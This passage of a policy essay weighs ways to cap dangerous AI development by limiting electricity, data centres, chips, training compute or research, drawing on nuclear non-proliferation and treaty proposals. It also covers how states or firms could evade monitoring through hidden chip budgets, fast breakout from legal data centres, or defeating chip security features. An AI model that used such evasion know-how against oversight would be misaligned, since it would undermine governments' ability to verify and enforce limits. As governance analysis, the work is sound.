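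Davidson considered the objection that countries trade, so the size that matters is that of a trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if the other three quarters traded freely among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from the rest. Davidson thought the United States might reach that share if it led in AI, and that it and its allies together already had. Members of such a bloc might also worry about being left behind later, because if 51 people out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can then do the same to the other 25. He didn't think this would necessarily stop a bloc with a shared ideology.

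Davidson took the diffusion of technology much more seriously. A country at the frontier has to make discoveries, while others can copy them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. In Sytsma's model this is a negative λx. Davidson expected the incentives to favour diffusion after AGI, because AI labour is most valuable when it works with factories, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems would teach workers in German factories to build better robots, and the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban some of its own companies' most profitable sales. He concluded that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

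Davidson also asked whether a single company could acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI started with $1 trillion of physical capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. He thought it unlikely that factories and robots would reproduce that quickly soon after AGI, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

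This is the best case so far for limiting wealth itself, because the actor's power comes from its economy. But the danger comes from one bloc's share of world output, not from the total. An authority could keep every bloc below half of world output, or keep trade and technology open enough for the others to catch up, while everyone got richer. However, the copying of technology that stops one country from outgrowing the others also gives more actors the means to build dangerous AI.

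## Choosing which input to cap

As AI technology spreads, an authority would have to restrain many actors at once, most of whom are doing nothing wrong. Ideally, it would limit an input that dangerous AI needs and ordinary life doesn't.

A cap could go at several points in the chain from money to a dangerous AI system. Money pays for electricity, data centres and chips, and the chips come from a few factories. Developers use research and chips to train models, and then people use the models. A good cap would cover most of the dangerous capability, and the authority could see when somebody broke it. People couldn't get round it by switching to something else, and it would leave harmless activity alone. It would therefore rate high in the first two columns below and low in the last two, though the ratings are rough.

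| Where the cap falls | Dangerous AI covered | Visibility | Ease of substitution | Harmless activity caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | Low: an actor can spend a larger share of a smaller income | Medium: governments can falsify statistics | High: money moves over from other spending | Very high: nearly everything people make |
| Electricity | Medium: only large sites need a lot | High: power stations are hard to hide | Medium: generators on site, or cuts to other users | Very high: homes, factories, hospitals |
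| Data centres | High for the largest models | High for large sites | Medium: smaller or converted buildings | High: banking, cloud storage, websites |
| Chip factories | Medium: future chips only | Very high: very few plants | Low: a new industry takes years | Medium: phones and cars too, if the rule covers all advanced chips |
| AI chips | High: includes chips already in use | High in large clusters, low in small ones | Low now, higher as ordinary chips improve | Medium: commercial AI and scientific computing |
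| Training runs | High for new models, none for existing or stolen ones | Low unless inspectors can enter data centres | Medium: better algorithms need less compute | Low: mostly developers of large models |
| Research | Medium: also covers methods that need few chips | Low: a few people can work unnoticed | Medium: forbidden work can pass as permitted work | Medium: university research and chip design |
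| Uses of models | Low: only models that a provider controls | High at a provider, very low on a private machine | High: open or stolen models | Low, if the rules are precise |

A cap on total output does badly partly because a government can easily offset it. If a government puts 1% of its output into forbidden AI and the authority cuts that output by 80%, the government can restore the programme by raising the share to 5%. Its people lose four fifths of their income, and the danger is unchanged.

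Further down the table, the difficulty is visibility. The authority wants to prevent training runs, but from outside, a data centre training a model can look much like one running a model for customers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They aren't sure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

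So a cap on a single input is unlikely to work well. An authority can instead use a visible input to track a dangerous activity, for example by counting chips to learn where to look for training runs. Nuclear inspectors do something similar with uranium.

### The Texas pause

Texas capped a broad input in August 2026, for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility regulator and ERCOT, which runs its main electricity grid, to stop connecting new data centres until they had audited every one. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) gives his reasons as affordable power, a reliable grid and water. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centres.

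Many of those projects were never going to be built. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT's first group study of large users excluded 373 projects that had requested a total of 302 gigawatts.

National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that the order doesn't distinguish between AI, cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage. The order probably doesn't apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. As a cap on dangerous AI, it would delay a cloud storage company but miss a company that trained a banned model in an existing data centre, or that brought in its own gas turbines as xAI did in Memphis.

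In September Abbott also ordered the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. Campaign groups noticed in October that the agency was still approving some data centres, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and asked for applications on paper. Outsiders had to point out the breach even though Texas was only monitoring its own permitting.

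The environmental agency resumed permits in mid-November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

Unlike the enforcers in the historical cases, Texans have immediate reasons to support a broad limit, such as electricity bills and drought, so a safety authority might find a cap on data centres easier to maintain than the Allies' ceiling on German steel. But if developers bring their own power stations and recycle their water, voters may lose interest in the pause even though the danger from AI is unchanged.

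The audit may be more useful to a safety authority than the pause. It covers how each developer is financed, how much power it expects to use and who controls it, which somebody looking for a hidden AI programme would want to know first.

### Why a cap on uranium and plutonium works as well as it does

A nuclear bomb needs material that can sustain a runaway chain reaction, which in practice means uranium-235 or plutonium. Natural uranium is only 0.7% uranium-235. The rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about 1% heavier. The uranium in a bomb is normally about 90% uranium-235, so engineers separate the two by spinning uranium gas in long chains of centrifuges, a process called enrichment. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. A reactor makes it from uranium-238, and a chemical plant then extracts it from the used fuel, which is so radioactive that workers must handle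 it by remote control.

Most of the work of building a nuclear bomb is making the fissile material. The United States spent nearly $2 billion on the Manhattan Project by the end of 1945. More than four fifths of that paid for the plants that produced uranium and plutonium, and about 4% paid for Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs. Knowledge could not have remained the main obstacle for long. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published literature, and they produced a design the laboratory judged workable.

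The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, places its cap on nuclear material. Members may build as many nuclear power stations as they like, but all except five promise not to make nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check. The agency keeps accounts of each country's uranium and plutonium and looks for any that is missing. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough for a possible first bomb. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities and quote its count of 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

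Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, which can't explode like a bomb. This gap between civilian and military material lets nuclear power grow under the cap. The world's reactors generated less than 100 terawatt-hours in 1970 and now generate more than 2,600 a year. World economic output has grown about fivefold over the same period. Five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1970, and nine have nuclear weapons today.

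Enriching natural uranium to 4% for reactor fuel takes about three quarters of the work of enriching it to 90% for weapons, so a country with a large civilian enrichment plant has already done most of the work of making weapons-grade uranium. Most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel from the dozen or so that can enrich uranium, which keeps the number of dangerous plants small. Supplier countries also became more careful after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

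### Why some poor countries got the bomb and many rich ones didn't

Pakistan started its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, when its economy produced around $10 billion a year. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of a European enrichment company, took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan in the mid-1970s. Pakistan then bought parts from European firms, often one component at a time. It could probably have built a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in 1998, when income per person was roughly $500 a year.

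North Korea took the plutonium route. Its reactor at Yongbyon resembled an old British design that used natural uranium and graphite, so it needed no enrichment plant. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in 1992 IAEA inspectors found that their samples didn't match the amount of plutonium it had declared. The inspections had worked, but other governments then spent more than a decade on negotiations, threats and a temporary freeze, because a war would have exposed Seoul to North Korean artillery. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

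In the terms of the original argument, *D* was long because the authority couldn't intervene, even though it had noticed in time. A famine in the 1990s killed several hundred thousand North Koreans, and perhaps many more, without ending the programme. It is hard to see how a cap on wealth could have done more to stop it.

Many much richer countries could have built bombs and chose not to. Japan holds more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's figure. Sweden worked on a weapon until the 1960s and gave up. American pressure helped to stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. These countries had allies who promised to protect them or who could withdraw something they valued, such as reactor fuel, trade or troops. Pakistan started its programme just after losing a war with India, and with it the eastern province that is now Bangladesh,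 home to more than half its people. Motive therefore explains more than wealth does about which countries built bombs.

Wealth still mattered at the beginning. The first five nuclear powers were large states that could pay to build a whole industry from scratch, and Pakistan could build a bomb cheaply partly because Khan had copied technology that richer countries had developed. A forbidden capability may therefore cost the first actor much more than later ones, so a wealth cap that stopped the first could fail to stop those who copy it.

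AI is harder to control this way than nuclear weapons, for two reasons. A power station has no use for bomb-grade uranium, but a company can use the same AI chips for permitted and forbidden work, so inspectors have to monitor how the chips are used as well as count them. A better algorithm can also train the same model with far fewer chips, whereas even the best-designed bomb needs fissile material.

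### A treaty on chips, training and research

Scher and colleagues drafted an agreement that tries to deal with both differences. They work on the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably cause human extinction. They want to stop anyone from building it, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe.

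The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and both would have a veto. A technical body under them would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. For every other country, this would look much like a singleton, since the draft denies AI chips to states that don't join and lets the coalition disrupt dangerous projects anywhere. It isn't strictly a singleton, because either leader could block the other.

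The limits on training are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations:

- A run above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance. Inspectors from both countries would be present, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs would need no permission.
- Developers could keep using older models that exceed the limit, but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

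By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4 used about 20 times the upper limit. The proposal sets the limit below what companies were already doing because algorithms keep improving and nobody knows in advance how capable a new model will be. It cites arms treaties as precedent for setting limits below existing levels. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the great powers scrap dozens of large warships.

A $10 billion data centre, at the size worked out earlier, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours, using about $700,000 of compute. To prevent such a run by limiting wealth, an authority would have to make nearly every firm in the world too poor to spend that much, so the cap has to control who can use the chips.

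Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, these chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Somebody with a cluster within the limit could therefore do small experiments unobserved but would find a forbidden run impractical. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters that still exceed the limit might have to move them into a shared facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

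Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan makes most of these chips, but China wouldn't recognise it as a party. The authors suggest copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts IAEA inspections without belonging to the treaty.

Inspectors inside a data centre would have several ways to tell permitted from forbidden work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than answering questions does, at least with the algorithms of 2025, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips answer questions. Inspectors could also measure power use or rerun a sample of the declared work. If they couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

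The agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI;
- ways to train large models outside monitored sites;
- improvements in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned work. To enforce this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organisations. The agreement would also offer asylum to whistleblowers.

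It sets no limit on anyone's income, and it would let people keep using the versions of ChatGPT and similar services that existed when it took effect. Companies could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and self-driving cars, and the technical body could exempt some of these from the training limits.

### Higher limits and "tool AI"

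Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent the same thing with much looser limits. In "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes capping the compute behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit and more than anyone had used when he wrote. He would also cap a system's running speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

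The speed limit covers a danger that a training limit misses. A company could train a permitted model and then run it on so many chips that it thinks faster than any human organisation could follow. An appendix to Keep the Future Human also defines which computation counts. The total includes data preparation, training and, if a developer trains a model on another model's output, the computation behind that output. The chain stops where a person has made a significant change. Counting this way makes it harder to divide one large project into several small ones on paper.

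Like MIRI's team, Aguirre compares AI compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control, since manufacturers can build the controls into them. A chip could connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working when its licence expired. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. A chip that answers a coded message within a thousandth of a second can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

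Aguirre says that current chips already have the hardware for a first version of this. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get round the existing security features, and they estimate that controls able to withstand a competent state would take two to five years to develop. Both may be right, because chip makers could probably enforce a limit against an ordinary company now, but a government with its own engineers and physical possession of the chips would be much harder to stop.

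Aguirre expects the compute caps to prevent superintelligence but not necessarily artificial general intelligence, for which he relies on legal liability, followed by licensing. Developers would be liable for any harm done by a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence, even without proof that they had been careless, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Ordinary liability rules would apply to a system that lacked at least one of the three properties. This gives a company with shareholders and assets a strong reason to avoid the combination, but it would do little to deter a government, which is unlikely to let anyone sue it over a secret programme.

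Aguirre calls AI that stays outside that combination "tool AI". His examples include AlphaGo, which plays Go better than any human but does nothing else, and general systems that answer questions but don't act on their own. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he argues that such tools can provide almost everything people want from AI. Physics and medicine already have capable researchers, and need better instruments more than replacements for them. He accepts that some cures would arrive later. But if superintelligence offered something that tools couldn't, people could still build it once they knew how to do so safely, whereas a disaster caused by haste might be permanent.

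That argument is most convincing for a delay of a few years. If the delay lasted several decades, most people now waiting for a cure would die without it. Aguirre's claim that little would be lost is also hard to test, because nobody can list the discoveries that only a more capable system would make. The economic growth that might be lost by relying on tool AI is a separate estimate.

### Objections

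Limits on research affect a much wider range of people than limits on chips. The rule about clusters affects people who own half a million dollars' worth of hardware, while the research rule could affect a lecturer preparing a course, a student with a better training method, or an engineer trying to make a chip use less electricity. The research rule also requires officials to decide what counts as progress towards superintelligence and to revise that decision constantly.

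Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that allowing it would lead to worse surveillance later. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two thirds every year, so an authority that allowed research would have to monitor ever smaller clusters, and eventually people's home computers. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current AI models, cut the compute needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A wholly different approach to AI might need very little compute.

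If their premises are right, their argument shows that the ban on research is needed, but it leaves open whether the ban can work. They think verification would be manageable because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff and perhaps a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced models. But they also estimate that tens of millions of people may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. Nuclear secrecy was a second line of defence behind the control of material, whereas limits on chips would lose their value if the research ban failed.

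The American legal precedent isn't firm either. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to use this law to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law violates free speech.

Some AI safety researchers who favour slowing down object that the ban would also slow their own work. They learn how to control advanced models partly by experimenting on them, and they hope such models will do some of the research. MIRI's team answers that early systems may be too weak to solve the hardest safety problems, and that systems strong enough to solve them may already be too dangerous to trust. The two sides disagree about whether any systems would be both capable enough to help and safe enough to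 trust. If such systems are possible, the agreement could still permit supervised experiments, because it lets the technical body make exceptions.

A more pressing difficulty is that the draft allows people to keep using existing models. In August 2025 the authors thought these models didn't obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much by themselves. A year later Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development. Even if that figure is generous, an agreement that started now would leave models in use that can do part of the forbidden research. They had written that once such a model exists, governments must control its use as well as training, which would require more intrusive inspection. That would move the cap to the last row of the table, where substitution is easiest, because anybody with a copy of the model and enough chips can run it.

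Such an agreement could make it easier for governments to oppress people, because it would give them a register of chips, a list of researchers and a reason to watch both. Its proposers reply that the danger is greater without it, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They suggest safeguards such as narrow powers, transparency and control shared between countries. But their argument is only convincing to people who think a superintelligence is likely soon, since anyone who expects slow progress would be weighing a certain increase in surveillance against an uncertain threat. The two countries with vetoes would also have nobody above them to correct a mistake, which is a smaller version of Bostrom's worry about a bad singleton.

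Others would rather put the effort into defences, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. MIRI's team supports that work but doubts that it would be enough, since some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, may remain cheap while defence is too expensive. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have an advantage until everyone has installed it.

One provision could also turn the agreement into nearly a cap on wealth. It lets the United States and China limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion", so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly train a forbidden model. While people do most of the work, such a limit would mainly hold back one industry. If AI did most of the work, the limit would act like the German steel ceiling, and two governments would set the growth rate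 of every other country's economy.

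## Working out whether a narrow cap holds while the economy grows

Two governments could limit training without setting everybody's growth rate if the limit held while people bought as many chips as they liked for other purposes. Whether it would hold depends on how quickly dangerous models get cheaper to train, how fast the owner of a legal data centre could break the limit, and how much prohibited training people could hide in a growing economy.

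### What cheaper training does to a fixed limit

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) attributes falls like this to better hardware, which performs more operations per dollar, and better algorithms, which get more performance out of each operation. If an actor invests *i* dollars, hardware turns them into *f*h(*i*) operations, and algorithms turn those into performance *p* = *f*a(*f*h(*i*)). The paper calls the combined function compute efficiency. When it improves, the conversion rate *r* in the original argument rises.

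Suppose a new capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by two thirds every year. A company with $30 million can afford it after a little over three years, and a hobbyist with $30,000 after about nine and a half. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. But the laboratory that spent $1 billion at the start can keep spending that much and get a better model each time. They call this the performance effect, and it keeps the laboratory ahead when the company matches its original model.

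The two effects together give society some time to prepare. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the interval between a leader's discovery and everybody else's a "critical period". During it, the leader can warn governments and use its better models to build defences.

A capability cap removes much of this advantage. If everybody has to train below the same limit, the laboratory can no longer buy a better model with its extra money, while the company and the hobbyist keep catching up. Pilz and colleagues describe the same thing happening when a technology reaches a natural ceiling, as handwritten digit recognition did in the early 2000s. So an authority that wants a stronger model for defence has to exempt somebody from the cap, probably itself.

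The exemption would help less against a catastrophe than against a rival. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a weaker one. Some of these specialised models also need far too little training compute to fall under a training limit. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundredth of the amount at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts to require approval.

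For general-purpose models, that draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, a legal run after three years does what would have taken 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much compute at the start. If it falls to a sixth, the factor is 216. The authority can undo this only by lowering the limit:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a fixed limit is worth after three years | Limit that would be as strict as 10²⁴ FLOP is today |
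|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 times as much | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 10 times | 1,000 times as much | 10²¹ |
| 20 times | 8,000 times as much | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |

GPT-4 used about 20 times the limit. Legal runs would match it in under three years at the 3-times rate and in about 20 months at the 6-times rate. GPT-4 has been in use since 2023 without causing a disaster, so legal runs that matched it wouldn't be a disaster either. The authority would have more to worry about a few years later, when legal runs matched whatever systems it had set the limit to prevent.

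A cap on wealth would loosen in the same way, but slightly faster. A limit in FLOP loosens only when algorithms improve, while a limit in dollars also loosens when chips get cheaper. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3 times a year, a trend that predates this year's memory shortage. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, a dollar buys 3.9 times as much capability after one year and 59 times as much after three. An authority that had capped world output at $100 trillion would have to lower the cap to $1.7 trillion after three years to keep it equally strict.

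Growth has a much smaller effect than a 27-fold gain from algorithms. In three years, an economy growing at 3% a year gets 9% bigger, and one growing at 30% gets 2.2 times bigger. An authority that froze everybody's income but let research continue would barely have slowed the loss of its cap.

### How fast efficiency is improving

It matters a great deal which row of the table is right, and nobody knows. The best-known estimate, published in 2024, is a factor of 3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers only models from 2023 to 2025 and gets 16 or 60, depending on the averaging method. Its author expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* surveys such studies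 and finds error bars running from about 1.1 to 300. Its author's best guess is 10, though he says this might vary from day to day.

One method shows why the range is so wide. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models to put every model on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* according to

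*C* = *k* · log *F* + *b*,

where *k* is how much capability extra compute adds and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they needed models of different sizes trained by the same recipe, and they had enough data for only three families, all from Meta and with four models each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

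The estimated yearly factor is sensitive to *k*, which is in the denominator of an exponent. The Llama 2 family's *k* of 0.20 gives a factor of about 4 a year, while the Llama 3.1 family's 0.12 gives about 20. Ho and colleagues suspect that the Llama 3.1 figure is off but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their overall range is a factor of 1 to 50 a year, and at 1 a fixed limit would never erode.

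The fastest estimates are also less relevant to new capabilities, because they track how cheaply somebody can match an existing model. Developers often do this by training a small model on the output of a large one. Epoch AI notes that this makes known capabilities cheaper but doesn't let anyone go beyond the large model. If the authority wants to prevent a capability that nobody has yet, the slower estimates are probably the better guide. If it sets the limit below models already in use, as the MIRI draft does, legal training runs may match those models very quickly and then improve more slowly.

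### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

A limit on compute might also slow the improvement of algorithms, and then none of the rates above would apply under the limit. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments that support the idea of a slowdown. In tiny runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, modern language models were about 8 times as efficient as LSTMs, the older design they replaced. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the gain is more than 20,000 times. Most of it comes from the switch to the transformer, which accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and from a later correction to the balance between a model's size and its training data. Both changes help more in larger runs.

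If that is typical, much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas came from running a couple of old ideas at larger scale, and a cap on scale would stop that progress. Epoch AI finds the argument suggestive but calls the extrapolation heroic, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP. It also thinks a lot of the improvement comes from better training data, which may not depend on scale. For instance, models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute.

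Barnett, who works with Scher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each had taken to develop. Nine had needed almost no training because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. About half of the 36 would still have been possible if a rule had limited every researcher to eight H100 chips. The same was true of a rule limiting total operations to the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

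His numbers understate the compute that research used, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at large scale. But researchers with less compute would also waste less. He found that the compute behind the typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that at that rate the median would reach around 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap might then slow research more than it would have in the past. A cap on compute alone still seems unlikely to stop research, which is why MIRI's researchers would also ban some of it.

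Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some such ban. He also sorts the ways of losing control by how hard they are to reverse. Governments can repair weak monitoring of data centres and, with difficulty, track down dispersed chips. He rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to undo, because a published method cannot be made secret again. If he is right, an authority that expects to want a cap in ten years loses some of its ability to enforce one each year it waits, however slowly the economy grows.

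### Breakout from legal capacity

A country or company might obey the limit for years and then break it with the chips it already has, and its breakout time could be very short. Suppose it runs a million H100-equivalents, about the size of xAI's Colossus 2, to serve customers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and half of that is a reasonable rate for real work, so the site would perform 10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a second. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of 2025's largest, would take a million seconds, or about 12 days.

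The MIRI draft would leave at most sixteen chips unregistered. Sixteen chips would need about 2,000 years for the same run, and they would lack the memory for a model of that size. MIRI's figures assume a number format that runs twice as fast, which would halve both times. An actor with legal chips therefore matters far more in breakout than someone with a few chips in a garage.

The twelve days cover only the arithmetic, not the months of experiments before a large run or the months of refinement after it. Large runs are also hard to compress into days, because the chips have to keep exchanging results, and some runs fail. Customers and inspectors would notice if a service that used a million chips went offline. But an actor could do much of the preparation legally on a small scale and start from a strong existing model. Better algorithms would also shorten the run. If they became 3 times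 as efficient each year, then after three years an equivalent run would take 10 hours on the million chips and 73 years on the sixteen chips. If they became 10 times as efficient each year, the sixteen chips would need only two years.

The American car industry is the usual example of civilian industry converted to war production. It built more than three million cars in 1941. In February 1942 the government stopped civilian production, and the industry went on to make about a fifth of the country's war equipment. Military spending rose from under 2% of national output in 1940 to nearly 40% in 1944. So a country that had been rich for decades without arming could arm within about three years.

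But car factories did not convert easily. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941, and the first complete bombers came out in the autumn of 1942. Production was poor for the next year, and the plant did not reach one bomber an hour until 1944. Ford had to design thousands of new tools because the ones that stamped out car doors could not make wings. A data centre needs no new tools, so *T* may be a few weeks or months for an AI company that has prepared, compared with two or three years for Willow Run.

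Specialists in nuclear weapons call this condition latency. A country has nuclear latency if it could build a bomb fairly quickly but hasn't. Japan, with its stock of plutonium and its engineers, is the standard example. Governments tolerate latency in countries they trust, but try to lengthen the breakout time of countries they don't, meaning the time needed to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium to lengthen its breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

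The United States left the agreement in 2018 and imposed sanctions that cut Iran's oil exports by more than half and shrank its economy. In 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. Iran's breakout time had fallen from a year to less than two weeks while the country got poorer. This is not a clean test, because Iran exceeded the limits partly in retaliation for the sanctions. Still, the narrow cap had held Iran back when it was richer, and becoming poorer did not stop it from advancing afterwards. Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants in June 2025.

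When *T* is short, an authority has to make *D* even shorter. Inspectors working inside data centres could do this for AI. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares an unapproved training run in an inspected centre to a plane taking off without the control tower noticing. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), which deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, concludes that governments could verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. According to the report, some could be verified with existing hardware, while others would need a large investment first.

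Detecting a breach is the easier half of *D*. If a company breaks the limit, its government can cut the power within hours. If the government itself breaks the limit, inspectors can report it, but other countries are left as they were with North Korea, knowing about the breach without a quick way to stop it. The safeguards therefore have to be physical and in place beforehand, such as slow connections between chips that would take months to replace, or a rule that no country may host more than a small share of the world's chips.

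Economic growth makes this worse if it comes from adding chips. A million H100-equivalents is about 2% of the world's stock today. If the stock grew by 30% a year, the same 2% share would be nearly 14 million after ten years, enough to do the 12-day run in 20 hours even without better algorithms.

### Hidden budgets

The other worry is an actor that hides all its chips. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year. If an actor can conceal 0.01% of that, its hidden budget is $10 billion, which at the prices worked out earlier buys a data centre with about 235,000 H100-equivalents. If the economy then grows by 30% a year for ten years and the actor can still hide the same share, the budget becomes 10 × 1.3¹⁰, or about $138 billion. At today's prices that buys 3.2 million H100-equivalents. If chip prices also kept falling by a factor of 1.3 each year, it would buy about 45 million, as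 many as the whole world has now.

The argument is much weaker with ordinary growth, because at 3% a year the hidden budget reaches only $13.4 billion after ten years. The concern is about an economy that AI has already sped up.

History suggests that governments can hide much more than 0.01% of output. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.3% of American output during its three years of heaviest spending, and most members of Congress who voted for the funds didn't know what they were for. But this was in wartime, under censorship. The project itself was also harder to hide than its budget. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Soviet intelligence had found out about it within a couple of years.

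The inspectors' budget can grow with the economy too. If the authority also receives 0.01% of output, its budget grows to the same $138 billion. The regular budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency is around €400 million, or less than 0.001% of world output, and governments could pay for far more inspection than they do. With 14 times as many inspectors searching an economy 14 times as large, the odds of finding any one secret site would stay about the same.

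The number of secret sites might grow with the economy. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of attempts. If only one actor can afford to try, there is a 5% chance that somebody succeeds. If growth lets 14 actors try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. The authority therefore loses ground even if both sides grow equally, because one success is enough for a catastrophe. It would have to raise its catch rate to about 99.6% to bring the risk back to 5%. But most actors who can afford to try won't, just as many rich countries have no nuclear weapons.

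The strongest reply is that inspectors can count chips more easily than money. A ministry can hide a billion dollars for AI in its road budget without leaving a trace, but a billion dollars' worth of AI chips comes out of one of a few factories, with memory from one of three companies, and somebody can record where each chip goes. Anyone buying chips in secret would also need a seller willing to hide the sale. Barnett thinks governments would find it considerably easier to track new chips than chips already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without records. He also worries that states might stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or keep inspectors out of military data centres.

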